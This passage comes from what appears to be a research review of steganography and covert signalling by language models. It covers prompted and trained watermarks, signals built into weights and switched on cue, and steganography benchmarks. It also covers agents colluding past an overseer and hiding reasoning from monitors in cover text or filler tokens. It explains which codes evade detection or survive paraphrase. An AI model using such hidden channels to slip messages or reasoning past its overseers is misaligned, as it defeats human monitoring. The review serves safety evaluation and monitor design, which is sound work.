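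Rewriting weakens all of these marks, but each kind of edit affects them differently. These are the detection rates for o3-mini's answers, again at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Mark | No edits | 30% of words replaced by synonyms | 30% of words deleted | Paraphrased by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word initials | 99.0% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 21.8% |
| Preferred vocabulary | 93.0% | 9.2% | 19.8% | 43.4% |
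| Sentence initials | 100% | 100% | 41.4% | 53.4% |

Replacing words hurt the vocabulary mark most because the researchers replaced only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and the green list consists of verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Paraphrasing removed the invisible characters completely.

The paper describes the other marks as robust to paraphrase, which is true of their AUCs (0.887 to 0.924) but less so of their detection rates. A receiver who expects a mark and can tolerate some false alarms could still use them after paraphrase, but the word-initial mark would be found only a fifth of the time, too rarely for a conference that might punish someone over one text.

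The most detailed figures from 2026 are for a version of Qwen3-14B that Liu, Chen and colleagues had trained to follow these instructions. A single paraphrase took 55% of its token-list texts, 37% of its word-initial texts and 39% of its sentence-initial texts below the 1% threshold. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.87. The sentence-initial AUC fell furthest, to 0.597, when a model summarised the text and then expanded the summary. That is unsurprising, since the new text doesn't keep the old sentences.

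In *SemTrace*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that marks based on letters or vocabulary will always involve a trade-off between being detectable, being unobtrusive and surviving a rewrite. They propose marking a text through the facts it mentions. For each document, they prepare 12 pairs of true but rarely mentioned facts and use a hidden instruction to ask the model to mention a particular fact from each pair. A second model then checks which facts the text states. A faithful paraphrase should keep the facts even if it changes every word. The model doesn't need to control letters or tokens, but the receiver has to know the document and its list of facts.

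### Marks in peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has used prompted marks to detect reviews written by chatbots. It hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, so that a chatbot given the file would produce a marked review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers add that the method is easy to circumvent and may catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste the chatbot's output directly into the form.

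This is weak evidence that models can control their output statistics, because such a mark can require only copying a string once. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar et al., 2025) describes a version in which the hidden text induces the model to include a set phrase that cites a randomly chosen surname.

The more demanding marks also work when the instruction is inside a document. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues put the instruction at the end of a full research paper, o3-mini's detection rates were 91% for word initials and 98% for sentence initials. GPT-4o mini's rate for invisible characters, the easiest mark, fell from 100% to 71%, so the long document made the instruction harder for the weaker model to follow.

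### Does it count if the prompt supplies the code?

An obvious objection to treating these experiments as evidence about covert signalling is that the prompt supplies the code. It specifies which letters or words to favour, and in the vocabulary test it includes the whole list. The model neither devises the code nor decides to use it, and anyone who reads the prompt can see it. On this view, the experiments measure instruction-following, and a high score is no more worrying than success at any other writing task with formal constraints.

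These experiments test capability. To signal covertly, a model has to be able to shift its word choices while still answering the question. Supplying the code lets researchers test that ability without also having to find out whether the model would invent a code or have any reason to use one. The objection is right that the experiments don't establish motive or invention, but that doesn't reduce the ability they measured.

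The prompt also makes the task easier. A model with the list in its context doesn't have to remember it, and a prompt that gives the mark priority lets the model sacrifice some quality for it. A covert sender would have to reproduce the code from memory or from a rule, and couldn't write prose like Gemini's without drawing attention. For the marks that models can already make, the detection rates are therefore probably higher than the same models could achieve unprompted.

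A low score also doesn't reliably show the upper limit of a model's ability. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured a detection rate of 2% on the token list when they only gave Qwen3-14B the instruction, and 94% after they trained it on the task. The network could evidently produce the bias, but didn't do so when only prompted.

Dasgupta and colleagues came closest to having a model devise the code, since a model wrote the marking instructions. But it passed them on in plain language, and the genetic-algorithms example suggests that some of its codes were just the topic's usual vocabulary.

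The hidden-document experiments weaken the objection in a different way. The user asks for a review without knowing about the mark, and the model is instructed not to reveal it. A model that complies uses a third party's code to send a signal that its user can't see. That third party could be another model whose messages end up in the same context, and then neither model would need to have invented or memorised anything in advance. However, the code has to appear somewhere in the input, so a monitor that reads the whole input has a chance of finding it.

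## Can training build a statistical signal into a model?

A prompted model has to follow a code it has just read. Training can instead put the code into the model's weights, so that the model writes marked text without a code in its prompt or special software around it.

### Copying a watermark into the weights

An early demonstration came from *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, a 2023 Stanford study. The researchers attached watermarking software to Llama 2 7B and used it as a teacher. They then trained a second copy without the software, the student, to write like the teacher.

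The researchers tried two methods. In the first, the software shifted the teacher's next-token distribution at every position in ordinary web text, and the student learned to match the shifted distribution. In the second, the teacher wrote 640,000 marked passages and the student learned to predict them token by token, which requires only the teacher's text. Each method used about 164 million tokens. Afterwards the student continued news articles for 200 tokens with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, and the researchers ran the watermark's usual detector on the output.

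One of the watermarks was the green list, with a quarter of the vocabulary green. Another, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, controls the random draw by using a keyed hash of the last few tokens to give each candidate token *w* a score $r_w$ between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest $r_w^{1/p(w)}$, where $p(w)$ is the model's probability for *w*. Averaged over all keys, every token comes up as often as it normally would. But any one key always gives the same token in the same context, so the student has to learn a particular token for each context.

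The table gives the AUC for telling marked text from human text. Text from an unmarked Llama 2 scored 0.50.

| Watermark | Preceding tokens that matter | Teacher with software | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 0 (one fixed list) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
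| Green list, bonus of 1 | 0 (one fixed list) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Green list, bonus of 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Aaronson's method | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Aaronson's method | 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Aaronson's method | 4 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The students learned a fixed list perfectly, and also a list that changed with the previous token. A third watermark follows one long secret sequence of scores. The students learned it almost perfectly when every text began at the same point in the sequence, and less well when there were 256 possible starting points.

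The size of the lists probably explains much of this pattern. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the lists take up 128 megabytes if they depend on one preceding token but 4 terabytes if they depend on two, which is about 300 times the size of the model's weights. A student can't memorise all of that, but it could learn the lists for common pairs. The study didn't test this explanation, but another result fits it. With two preceding tokens, five times as much training lowered the median *p*-value (the chance that unmarked text would score as high) from 0.1 to 0.012.

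The student's mark doesn't depend on how the software draws tokens. When the list depended on one preceding token, the median *p*-value was 7 in a billion at temperature 1 and about 1 in a trillion under greedy decoding. Lower temperatures widen the gap the student has learned to put between green and red tokens.

The watermark itself made the text somewhat worse, and training a model to produce it added a smaller loss. For that same list, perplexity was 11.8 without a watermark, 16.5 when the software added it, and 17.6 and 19.2 for the two students.

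### How well the copy holds up

Later work found the copying less complete with a newer model. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, trained Llama 3 8B to imitate a teacher that used a bonus of 1 and a list set by one preceding token. The AUC fell from 0.99 for the teacher to 0.84 for the student. With two preceding tokens, the student's AUC was 0.54, even with a bonus of 2. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so there are 16 times as many possible pairs, which may explain the difference from the Stanford results.

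Xue and colleagues' remedy was to adapt the code to the student. Alongside the student, they trained a small network that chose which tokens to favour based on the meaning of the preceding ten words. Training moved the network towards preferences that the student could reproduce, and the detector then used the network's final version. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 92% of the student's texts, compared with 83% for an ordinary learned green list. The adapted mark also damaged the text less, with a perplexity of 4.2 compared with 4.9. With a network that didn't adapt, the detection rate was 86%, so adaptation accounted for only part of the improvement.

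These marks fade when someone trains the model further on ordinary text. The Stanford students lost theirs this way, and Xue and colleagues measured how quickly it happens:

| Further training on mathematics | Ordinary learned green list | Adapted mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% |
| 300 steps | 48% | 70% |
| 1,500 steps | 23% | 37% |

These are detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. Compressing the weights did much less damage. The researchers traced the loss to the red tokens in ordinary text, which push the model back towards its original behaviour. Further training on marked text preserved the mark. A learned signal therefore seems to last only if later training data supports it, or at least doesn't contradict it.

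### When a mark in the weights isn't a skill

A model's weights can contain a statistical mark without the model having learned anything about signalling. *OpenStamp* adds a fixed matrix to the final layer, which turns the model's internal vector into logits. This raises the logits of tokens on one of several green lists, depending on the vector's direction. The rest of the model is unchanged. A detector that compares the marked and unmarked versions of the model catches at least 99% of marked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. From the output alone, we couldn't tell this mark from a green list that a student model had learned over thousands of training steps.

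Developers can also train a mark into a model without meaning to. *TextSeal* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on watermarked reasoning that a teacher model wrote for a set of problems. The small model inherited a detectable bias from all three watermarks tested, including SynthID. Each watermark depended on the three preceding tokens, which is more context than the Stanford student models could learn well. But the test pooled evidence from many of the small model's predictions, so it could detect a bias too weak to show in one text. A company that trains on watermarked text from another company's model could end up with a bias it has no use for.

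Reinforcement learning is a third way to build in a signal. *MarkTune* (2025) uses the detector's score on the model's own writing as a reward, rather than training the model on marked text. This makes the model's text easier to detect while preserving its quality. It looks a little more like a model discovering how to signal, since nobody shows it which words to use. However, the reward comes from a detector that already has the key, and the model gets feedback on the signal's strength after every text.

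### A signal the model can switch

None of these marks is deliberate in the sense used here, because they're present whether or not an instruction or goal calls for them.

In a small individual project from 2026, a researcher trained Llama 3.1 8B to switch between two signals. The researcher divided the vocabulary into red and blue tokens, used outside software to produce 644 replies biased towards one colour or the other, and trained the model on them for about an hour and a half on a single GPU. The model then favoured red or blue tokens depending on one word in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The prompt didn't list which tokens were red or blue, so the model must have stored that information in its weights.

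Counting red and blue tokens identified the mode of a reply 81.92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the counts in each mode follow bell curves of equal width, the two averages are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. One reply therefore gives fairly weak evidence, far below the *z* = 4 threshold a watermark detector would use, but several replies in the same mode would together reach it.

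The split followed the model's internal representation of tokens, which places tokens with related meanings near each other. The researcher first used an arbitrary split into odd and even token numbers, but replaced it to make the code easier to learn from limited data, and did not report how well the first split worked. The Stanford students learned an arbitrary fixed list, but from far more text. Even at 500 tokens per reply, 644 replies would be about a five-hundredth of that text. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) compared the two kinds of code and found that fine-tuned models conveyed hidden information much more reliably when the code followed the model's own representation of tokens.

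To test whether the signal could be useful, the researcher took 200 multiple-choice questions and had the trained model rewrite the correct answers in red mode and the wrong ones in blue mode. A program that picked the reddest answer was right 44.4% of the time, up from 12.2% before the rewriting. However, the model often turned a short phrase into a full sentence, which gave it more tokens to colour. No monitor checked the answers, although the original plan included one.

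The switching was also incomplete. When the system prompt set no mode, the model's text drifted towards blue, so the training had changed its ordinary writing too. The experimenter set the mode for each answer, so the project didn't test whether the model could choose when to signal. Although the result says very little about anything more ambitious, it is good evidence, for a small project with one model and one final training run, that a model can store a simple two-way code and apply it on cue.

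### Which codes can models learn?

A red or blue mode carries a single bit per reply. *StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, covers longer messages. It took 18 ways of hiding information in text from the literature and fine-tuned models on examples of each. Some schemes choose between interchangeable words. Others change the text's grammar or structure, or control the distribution the whole text is sampled from.

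Training worked when the encoding consisted of local choices between tokens. The bit error rate was between 0.007 and 0.032 for one word-choice scheme and between 0.002 and 0.017 for another, compared with 0.4 in the earlier 60:40 example. If errors are independent, a 32-bit message would arrive without mistakes 94% of the time at an error rate of 0.002 and 35% of the time at 0.032. A little error correction would repair most of the remaining messages.

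Schemes that needed control over structure or over a whole distribution were far less reliable, and several collapsed during training. This fits how a model works, since choosing between two synonyms only requires adjusting a few logits at one position. Controlling sentence structure requires planning ahead, which is also why the last word of a sentence was much harder to control than the first in the acrostic tests. Matching exact probabilities requires a skill that instruction-tuned models mostly lack, as the coin and word tests showed.

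Surprisingly, small and mid-sized models often did as well as larger ones on the schemes that could be trained at all. Even small models can apparently learn hidden signalling through simple word choices. Success seems to depend more on the kind of code than on the model's general ability.

### An upper bound from purpose-built layers

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* shows how much a model can hide when researchers design part of it for that purpose. The researchers froze an existing model, added a few new layers at the end, and trained only those layers to carry secrets. The figure of 1.8 bits per token mentioned earlier comes from the resulting model, MEC-LLM.

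MEC stands for minimum-entropy coupling, a mathematical way of pairing messages with texts. It makes the text carry as much information as possible about the message while ensuring that, across random messages, each text appears exactly as often as it normally would. For example, if a model would choose "big" and "large" equally often, a random hidden bit can decide between them without changing those frequencies. In theory, no perfectly undetectable scheme can carry more information, but MEC-LLM only approximates this ideal.

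Even when no one interferes with the channel, its bit error rate is 12.8%, so about 16 bits of a 128-bit secret are recovered incorrectly. If the errors are independent, the channel could reliably carry at most about 0.8 bits per token with error correction, instead of 1.8. That is still nearly 30 times the maximum for a 60% two-way bias.

A text classifier could barely detect this model's hidden messages (AUC 0.62), while a classifier with the full logits detected them perfectly (1.00). This is probably because the added layers push each next-token distribution towards whatever the current secret requires, even though the text looks normal when averaged over many secrets. Only the logits, not the finished text, show how confident the model was about each word.

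Paraphrasing the text destroyed the message. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote it under 13 different instructions, from minimal edits to a complete restructuring, the bit error rate rose to 48.7%. That is about 62 wrong bits out of 128, and random guessing would get 64 wrong on average. The prompted marks in the previous section survived paraphrasing better, but they only had to convey that a mark was present, with evidence spread over a whole text.

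MEC-LLM is an engineered component. Its developers supplied the architecture, the training objective and the receiver, and the original model's weights never changed. MEC-LLM shows that a language model's output can carry a large hidden payload, but it gives almost no evidence that a model would develop a similar ability in ordinary training.

### Training a model to sample accurately

Language models mostly fail when asked to sample at a stated probability, but fine-tuning can correct much of this. In an early demonstration, *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for a random number from 1 to 10, and it answered 5 more than 60% of the time. They then trained it to give all ten answers equal probability, using a set of trainable parameters less than 0.1% the size of the model, and it chose almost evenly. Models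 trained on several kinds of random choice also gave more varied answers on kinds that weren't in their training, such as naming a fruit or a country.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, extended this to 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models on 24 families of probability distributions and tested them on 12 others. The error on the new families typically fell by a factor of two to four.

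Some of the improvement carried over from numbers to words. Before training, Gemma 3 27B put 90% of its probability on about two first tokens when asked for things like a random city or animal. After training, it spread the same share over 63. Results were mixed on a better test of control during ordinary writing, in which models had to place the correct answers to exam questions evenly over positions A to D. Qwen3-14B's distance from an even split fell from 0.28 to 0.18, while Gemma 3 27B got slightly worse under one of the two training methods. Many models also became somewhat worse at arithmetic, possibly because they had practised giving short answers without reasoning.

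### Why one score for the whole group teaches nothing

Both of these studies used supervised training, in which researchers specify the right probabilities or supply examples drawn from them. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives rewards. No single coin flip is right or wrong, so a reward has to depend on many flips together.

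The training used a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and each reply gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, then makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Scoring how well the whole group matches the target and giving every reply that score would teach the model nothing, because subtracting the average would leave zero for every reply.

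The solution is to reward each reply according to whether its outcome is too rare or too common among the others:

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the outcome of reply *i*, $q(x_i)$ is its target probability, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is that outcome's share of the other replies in the group. The share excludes reply *i* because counting it would push the model towards fewer outcomes. Apart from a small effect of subtracting the average, the expected update reduces the squared difference between the model's distribution and the target.

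Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group of 64 replies contains 60 heads and 4 tails. For each head, 59 of the other 63 replies are heads (94%), so its reward is about −0.47. For each tail, 3 of the other 63 replies are tails (5%), so its reward is about +0.50. Subtracting the group average of −0.41 leaves each head with about −0.06 and each tail with about +0.92. Tails therefore become more likely until the shares roughly match the target.

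In the paper's main example, the target probability of heads was 0.005. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, gave heads a probability of 0.678 before training and 0.041 afterwards. That is still about eight times the target, but the error fell from 67 percentage points to less than 4.

When Arabi and colleagues kept only the sign of the reward and discarded its size, training worked about as well on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes. They also tried to fix the single group score by splitting each group into four and comparing the parts, but on most of the training targets the typical error was the same after training as before.

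The gains shrank as the tests moved further from the training targets. Error was measured as total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance, leaving out one family with many rare outcomes. It fell by 79% on the training targets, 67% on new settings of the same families, and 36% on five families the model had never seen. A training run took about one GPU-hour and barely changed scores on general knowledge and instruction-following. Supervised training on the same targets fitted them better but lowered the knowledge score by 10 points and the instruction-following score by 23.

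Reinforcement learning can strengthen a choice only if the model sometimes makes it, which limits its use for signalling. If all 64 replies in a group are heads, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. In the 70:30 test, GPT-4o gave the less likely answer a probability of about 4 in 10 million, so only about one group in 40,000 would contain it.

All of these results involve a limited set of possible outcomes, and the choice is usually the model's whole answer. Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future work. The Stanford watermark students come closer to what a covert sender would need, because they learned to shift word choices by a set amount while writing prose. With a fixed list and a bonus of 1, the student trained on probabilities produced a slightly stronger watermark than its teacher. Training can therefore install a modest bias at roughly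 the intended strength, but nobody in these experiments trained a model to keep an arbitrary word at a set rate, such as 75%, across varied conversations.

### What trainability implies for untrained models

Most models in use have had no training in signalling, and these results bear on them in two different ways.

These training results make a model's failure under prompting less reassuring, as Qwen3-14B's improvement on the token list after training already suggested. Little training may be needed. A few hundred replies were enough for a crude two-way signal, and one GPU-hour greatly improved a small model's sampling. Because a prompt may reveal only part of a model's ability, someone who wants to know what it could do should train a copy of it.

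But success after training doesn't mean an untrained model has the skill or would develop it. In nearly all of these experiments, people chose the code and then supplied correct examples or a reward computed from it. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, by Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), models learned to hide given messages within a few hundred to about two thousand supervised steps. Schulz and colleagues stress that such results are upper bounds on capability, not estimates of how likely the capability is to arise in deployment.

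Ordinary training gives a model neither examples of a covert statistical signal nor a reward for producing one. Human text doesn't favour the tokens on a watermark's secret "green list", which are the ones a watermarked model uses more often, and further training on ordinary text gradually removes a watermark the model has learned. A model could still learn a watermark from another model's text, or learn to signal because its training happened to reward getting information past a monitor. Whether a deployed model can signal this way may therefore depend more on its training data and rewards than on its size.

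These experiments also suggest which codes to look for first if a model did learn to signal. Models most easily learned codes made of local word choices, using either a fixed list or one that followed their own representation of tokens. An observer with enough text can expose a fixed list by counting. Lists that changed with several preceding tokens are much harder to expose, but students also learned them least well. MEC-LLM partly avoided this trade-off, but it needed layers built for the purpose and could be detected from its logits.

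## How much hidden information do models carry in tests?

Favouring red tokens over blue ones is much simpler than sending a sentence. Steganography evaluations test whether models can send a particular message by having one model hide it and another try to read it.

### How a steganography evaluation works

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 7,200 texts from three models. The encoder, the model that writes the text, receives an ordinary request (the cover task), a secret phrase (the payload) and a rule for hiding it. The decoder receives the finished text, the request, the rule and the limits on the phrase's length (one to four words and at most 20 characters), and tries to name the phrase. A monitor receives only the request and the text, and rates how suspicious the text looks from 0 to 10.

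They also wrote a program that is given the phrase and searches the text for it. This distinguishes cases where the encoder didn't write the message from cases where the decoder failed to read it. The program needs a baseline, because a search through enough patterns will eventually find a short phrase by accident. When the researchers ran their less obvious searches on 1,500 texts with the wrong phrase, they found no matches.

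The decoder's baseline is the success rate of guessing, which halves with each bit added to the payload. In a separate experiment, the encoder hid a few bits in a text by choosing between two near-synonyms at a set point for each bit. The prompt supplied the word pairs, and each model decoded its own texts.

| Bits hidden | Guessing | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
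| 2 | 25.0% | 91.7% | 83.8% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 93.5% | 81.8% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 90.7% | 75.7% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 89.5% | 75.7% | 4.3% |

Llama's 22.8% on two bits looks like a modest ability, but guessing would do as well. GPT-5.4 mini got fewer messages right as they grew longer, yet it was sending more information. If a receiver picks the right one of *M* equally likely messages with probability *p*, the text carries at least

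$$\log_2 M - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(M-1)$$

bits, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. For GPT-5.4 mini, this minimum rises from 1.1 bits with a two-bit payload to 3.0 bits with a five-bit payload. An accuracy therefore means little unless we also know the size of the payload.

Concealment is harder to score. Many evaluations ask a language model whether a text looks suspicious, but *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that this fails in both directions. Hidden content can look normal, and odd wording can be a harmless result of training. The paper's alternative, the steganographic gap between agents with and without the code, also has a normalised form,

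$$1 - \frac{I_{\text{without code}}}{I_{\text{with code}}},$$

where each *I* is the amount by which the text improves that agent's performance on some task. If a text raises the receiver's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other agent's by 5, the result is 0.75, so three quarters of the benefit depends on knowing the code.

### What GPT-4 could do in 2024

Motwani and colleagues gave the first formal account of secret collusion between frontier language models. Their framework distinguishes weaker observers that read the agents' messages from stronger ones that can also see the agents' internal states and rerun the agents. Either kind may be active, meaning it can also add or alter messages.

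They prove that even if an observer paraphrases every message perfectly, agents can still send hidden information, up to the entropy of the meanings they choose. For example, an agent that can propose any of eight equally sensible plans can send up to 3 bits through its choice, however the observer rewords the proposal.

The framework also breaks steganography down into component skills. The simplest methods edit an existing text and need only a shared code. Provably secure methods need more, such as encrypting a message or working out one's own logits. GPT-4 could do the simpler tasks but mostly not the harder ones:

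- It encoded and decoded text correctly 92% of the time in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and 54% of the time in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places.
- It couldn't encrypt text with a shared secret key by itself, but could do so by running code.
- It could sometimes write out logits for whole sentences, but only in toy settings.
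- It could find minimum-entropy couplings, the pairing of messages with texts that MEC-LLM approximates, only up to dimension 2, which is about enough to pair one hidden bit with one two-way word choice.

In the full test, GPT-4 agents managed about 26% of the time to coordinate through edited text without alerting an overseer. GPT-4 did markedly better than five weaker models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, on the same tests. In a staged investment scenario, GPT-4 refused to pass on insider information until it and the user had knowledge in common that the overseer seemed to lack and that could serve as a code. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security would probably contain models of that generation, but that the rapid improvement called for continued testing.

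### What counted as success

*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) tested prompted models and models trained with reinforcement learning, and described their abilities as rudimentary. The best success rate was 65% with a 24-bit payload for prompted models and 60% with a 4-bit payload for trained ones. A 24-bit payload can encode any of about 17 million messages, compared with 16 for a 4-bit payload. If each success was a complete message, the formula above gives at least about 15 bits for the prompted model and 1.5 bits for the trained one.

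The two rates also measure different things. The prompted models were scored on "undetected accuracy", which required a message to be decoded correctly and to get past an observer. In the training experiment, an encoder turned the message into a cover text, a decoder tried to recover it, and both were rewarded when the decoder was right. The models had to develop the code themselves, so the 60% mostly reflects how far they had come to agree on one. Both figures are maximums, not averages.

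The same study found that models hid information much better when given explicit guidance on the algorithm. But models differ greatly in how well they can apply even a complete rule. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same six rules and had each model read its own texts.

| Rule supplied in the prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letters of successive sentences | 79% | 61% | 99% |
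| First letters of every other sentence | 72% | 9% | 95% |
| Base64 | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| Hexadecimal | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| Substitute alphabet | 38% | 72% | 88% |
| Eight-bit binary | 5% | 13% | 83% |

Each cell shows the share of phrases the decoder recovered across 400 texts. The models could reason before writing and before reading, so none of the results are for unaided generation.

In many of the successes, the message was barely hidden. Under the Base64 rule, 352 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 400 texts and 329 of GPT-5.4 mini's contained the phrase's complete standard code as a visible string. Anyone who noticed the string could decode it with ordinary software. In an extended version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B recovered the message from 9.3% of its texts, but most of those texts contained the message in plain words.

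A model has to write at least 29 sentences to spell out a 15-letter phrase in the first letters of every other sentence. Of GPT-5.4 mini's 400 texts, 337 were too short for their phrases, and 46 of the remaining 63 had at least one wrong letter.

Gemini's 83% under the binary rule is the best evidence of low-level control in the study. Most of its texts carried the phrase in word lengths or first letters, although the rule mentioned neither, and none contained a visible code of zeros and ones. One text carried a 12-character phrase without error in 96 consecutive words, at one bit per word. That rate is more than thirty times the ceiling of 0.029 bits per token for a 60:40 bias.

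Tailor and colleagues found these patterns only by looking through the texts, so they treat the patterns as exploratory. When they added them to the checking program, the share of Gemini's texts with a verifiable message rose from 42.8% to 71.0%, and Gemini went from last place to first. An evaluator who looked only for the expected code would have ranked Gemini worst of the three at hiding messages.

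The patterns made the writing worse, however. The 96-word passage, about a sports league, contains phrases such as "few bad weeks from work stops now". A monitor that didn't know the code nearly always rated Gemini's texts with the word-length pattern as more suspicious than Gemini's ordinary replies (AUC 0.98). It was less reliable for one of the first-letter patterns (AUC 0.72).

The synonym code was far less conspicuous. With four bits per text, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 400 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 99%. When each model also acted as the monitor, it rated the texts with hidden bits as less suspicious than ordinary replies, with AUCs of about 0.28. An observer who reversed the ranking could still detect the texts with an AUC of about 0.72. The researchers didn't match the ordinary replies to the same requests, so the code may not explain the difference in ratings.

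### When the decoder fails, or guesses

Reading a pattern can be harder than writing it. All three models read the same 158 texts with the word-length pattern, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one.

To find out why, Tailor and colleagues tested the two steps of decoding separately on 72 of Gemini's texts, which used various patterns. They first told the two weaker readers which pattern to look for and where it began and ended. GPT-5.4 mini copied out the hidden symbols correctly from 29 texts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 31. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols instead, GPT-5.4 mini worked out all 72 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out 56. The readers therefore struggled mainly to extract letters and lengths from the text, as we'd expect of models that read tokens. A short program can do this easily, so a monitor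 may be better off with a script than with another language model, provided that someone has thought of the right pattern.

The decoder can also recover more information than the text contains. The encoders used only 412 different phrases across the study, so a receiver with the full list would need 8.7 bits to identify one, compared with the 96 bits in the binary code for a 12-character phrase. The decoder didn't have the list, but it could use the fact that the answer was a short English phrase to repair mistakes.

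An editing experiment suggests that Gemini corrected errors in the hidden messages it read. Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in texts that Gemini had read correctly. Gemini still gave the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and gave the altered one in only 4. For instance, it read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text and not just guessing from the topic. Many of the one-letter changes produced misspellings, which a model is likely to correct. This correction makes the channel more reliable for natural phrases but wouldn't help with a random string, such as a password. A success rate for English phrases may therefore overstate how well a model could send arbitrary data.

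### Computing an answer and hiding it at the same time

In all of these tests, the encoder knows the message before it starts writing, but a model hiding its reasoning from a monitor would have to work out the message as it wrote. *NEST* (2026) tested this with 34 models, from past generations to the frontier, on five datasets. Each model had to solve a problem while writing a coherent answer to an unrelated question, and hide its intermediate results in that answer.

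The study compared accuracy on the hidden problem with three baselines, in which the model reasoned openly, answered immediately, or had filler tokens (meaningless tokens such as a row of dots) in place of reasoning.

In a separate counting task, the prompt supplied the numbers to hide, so the model didn't have to compute anything. Claude Opus 4.5 embedded sequences of eight single digits correctly every time. On harder, four-digit sequences, it got 92% of the numbers right but the complete sequence only 54% of the time. Eight random digits would carry 26.6 bits, but a predictable count carries much less because the receiver can continue it after the first number.

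On the reasoning problems, where models had to compute and hide their working at the same time, they were more accurate in every comparison when they wrote filler tokens, such as a row of dots, than when they hid their reasoning in prose. The comparisons used a paired test, which is based on the problems that a model solved under one condition but not the other.

Filler is a tougher baseline than it sounds. Any cover text gives a model extra tokens, and with them extra computation, before it has to answer. If hidden reasoning beat an immediate answer, the extra tokens alone might explain it, and comparing with filler controls for that. Early tests found that filler did nothing for the models of the time, but this has changed. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, measured large gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2:

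| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, with filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small systems of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |
| A letter in the name of an unnamed place or thing | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Adding two recalled facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

The models were calculating at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values, such as the first of two numbers to be added, from the internal states there. When they copied those states from one problem into another, the model's answer to the second often shifted towards the answer to the first. The dots themselves encode nothing, so only a monitor with access to the internal states has anything to decode.

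This suggests why hidden reasoning does worse. A model writing filler can devote each position to the problem, while a model writing a cover text has to advance the calculation and find a word that both encodes the latest result and fits a sentence about something else, all within the computation available for one token. Even mild disruption seems to matter, since Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled numbers or letters helped DeepSeek V3 about 10 percentage points less than ordered ones.

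A little direct evidence suggests that a second task interferes with the first. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured the longest row of identical items a model could count while also doing a second task. Claude Sonnet 5's limit fell to 67% of normal when it also had to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell to 81% when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, but a control text of the same length lowered it to 91%, and the two results were too close to tell apart. Other second tasks had no clear effect on counting. The experiment involved no hidden messages, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

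*NEST* also attributes the failure to the combined load, not to a lack of room in the text, which fits Claude Opus 4.5's success when it only had to embed information. A model that can't reason covertly might therefore still pass on a short result it has already worked out.

In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 explicitly refused the instruction to hide its reasoning but still produced a partly valid encoding. Some of these partial matches could be coincidences, but an evaluator who excludes refusals without checking their text would miss them.

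### The studies side by side

The tests differ too much for their accuracy percentages to show a trend, so the last column, which lists what the model had to control, is more informative.

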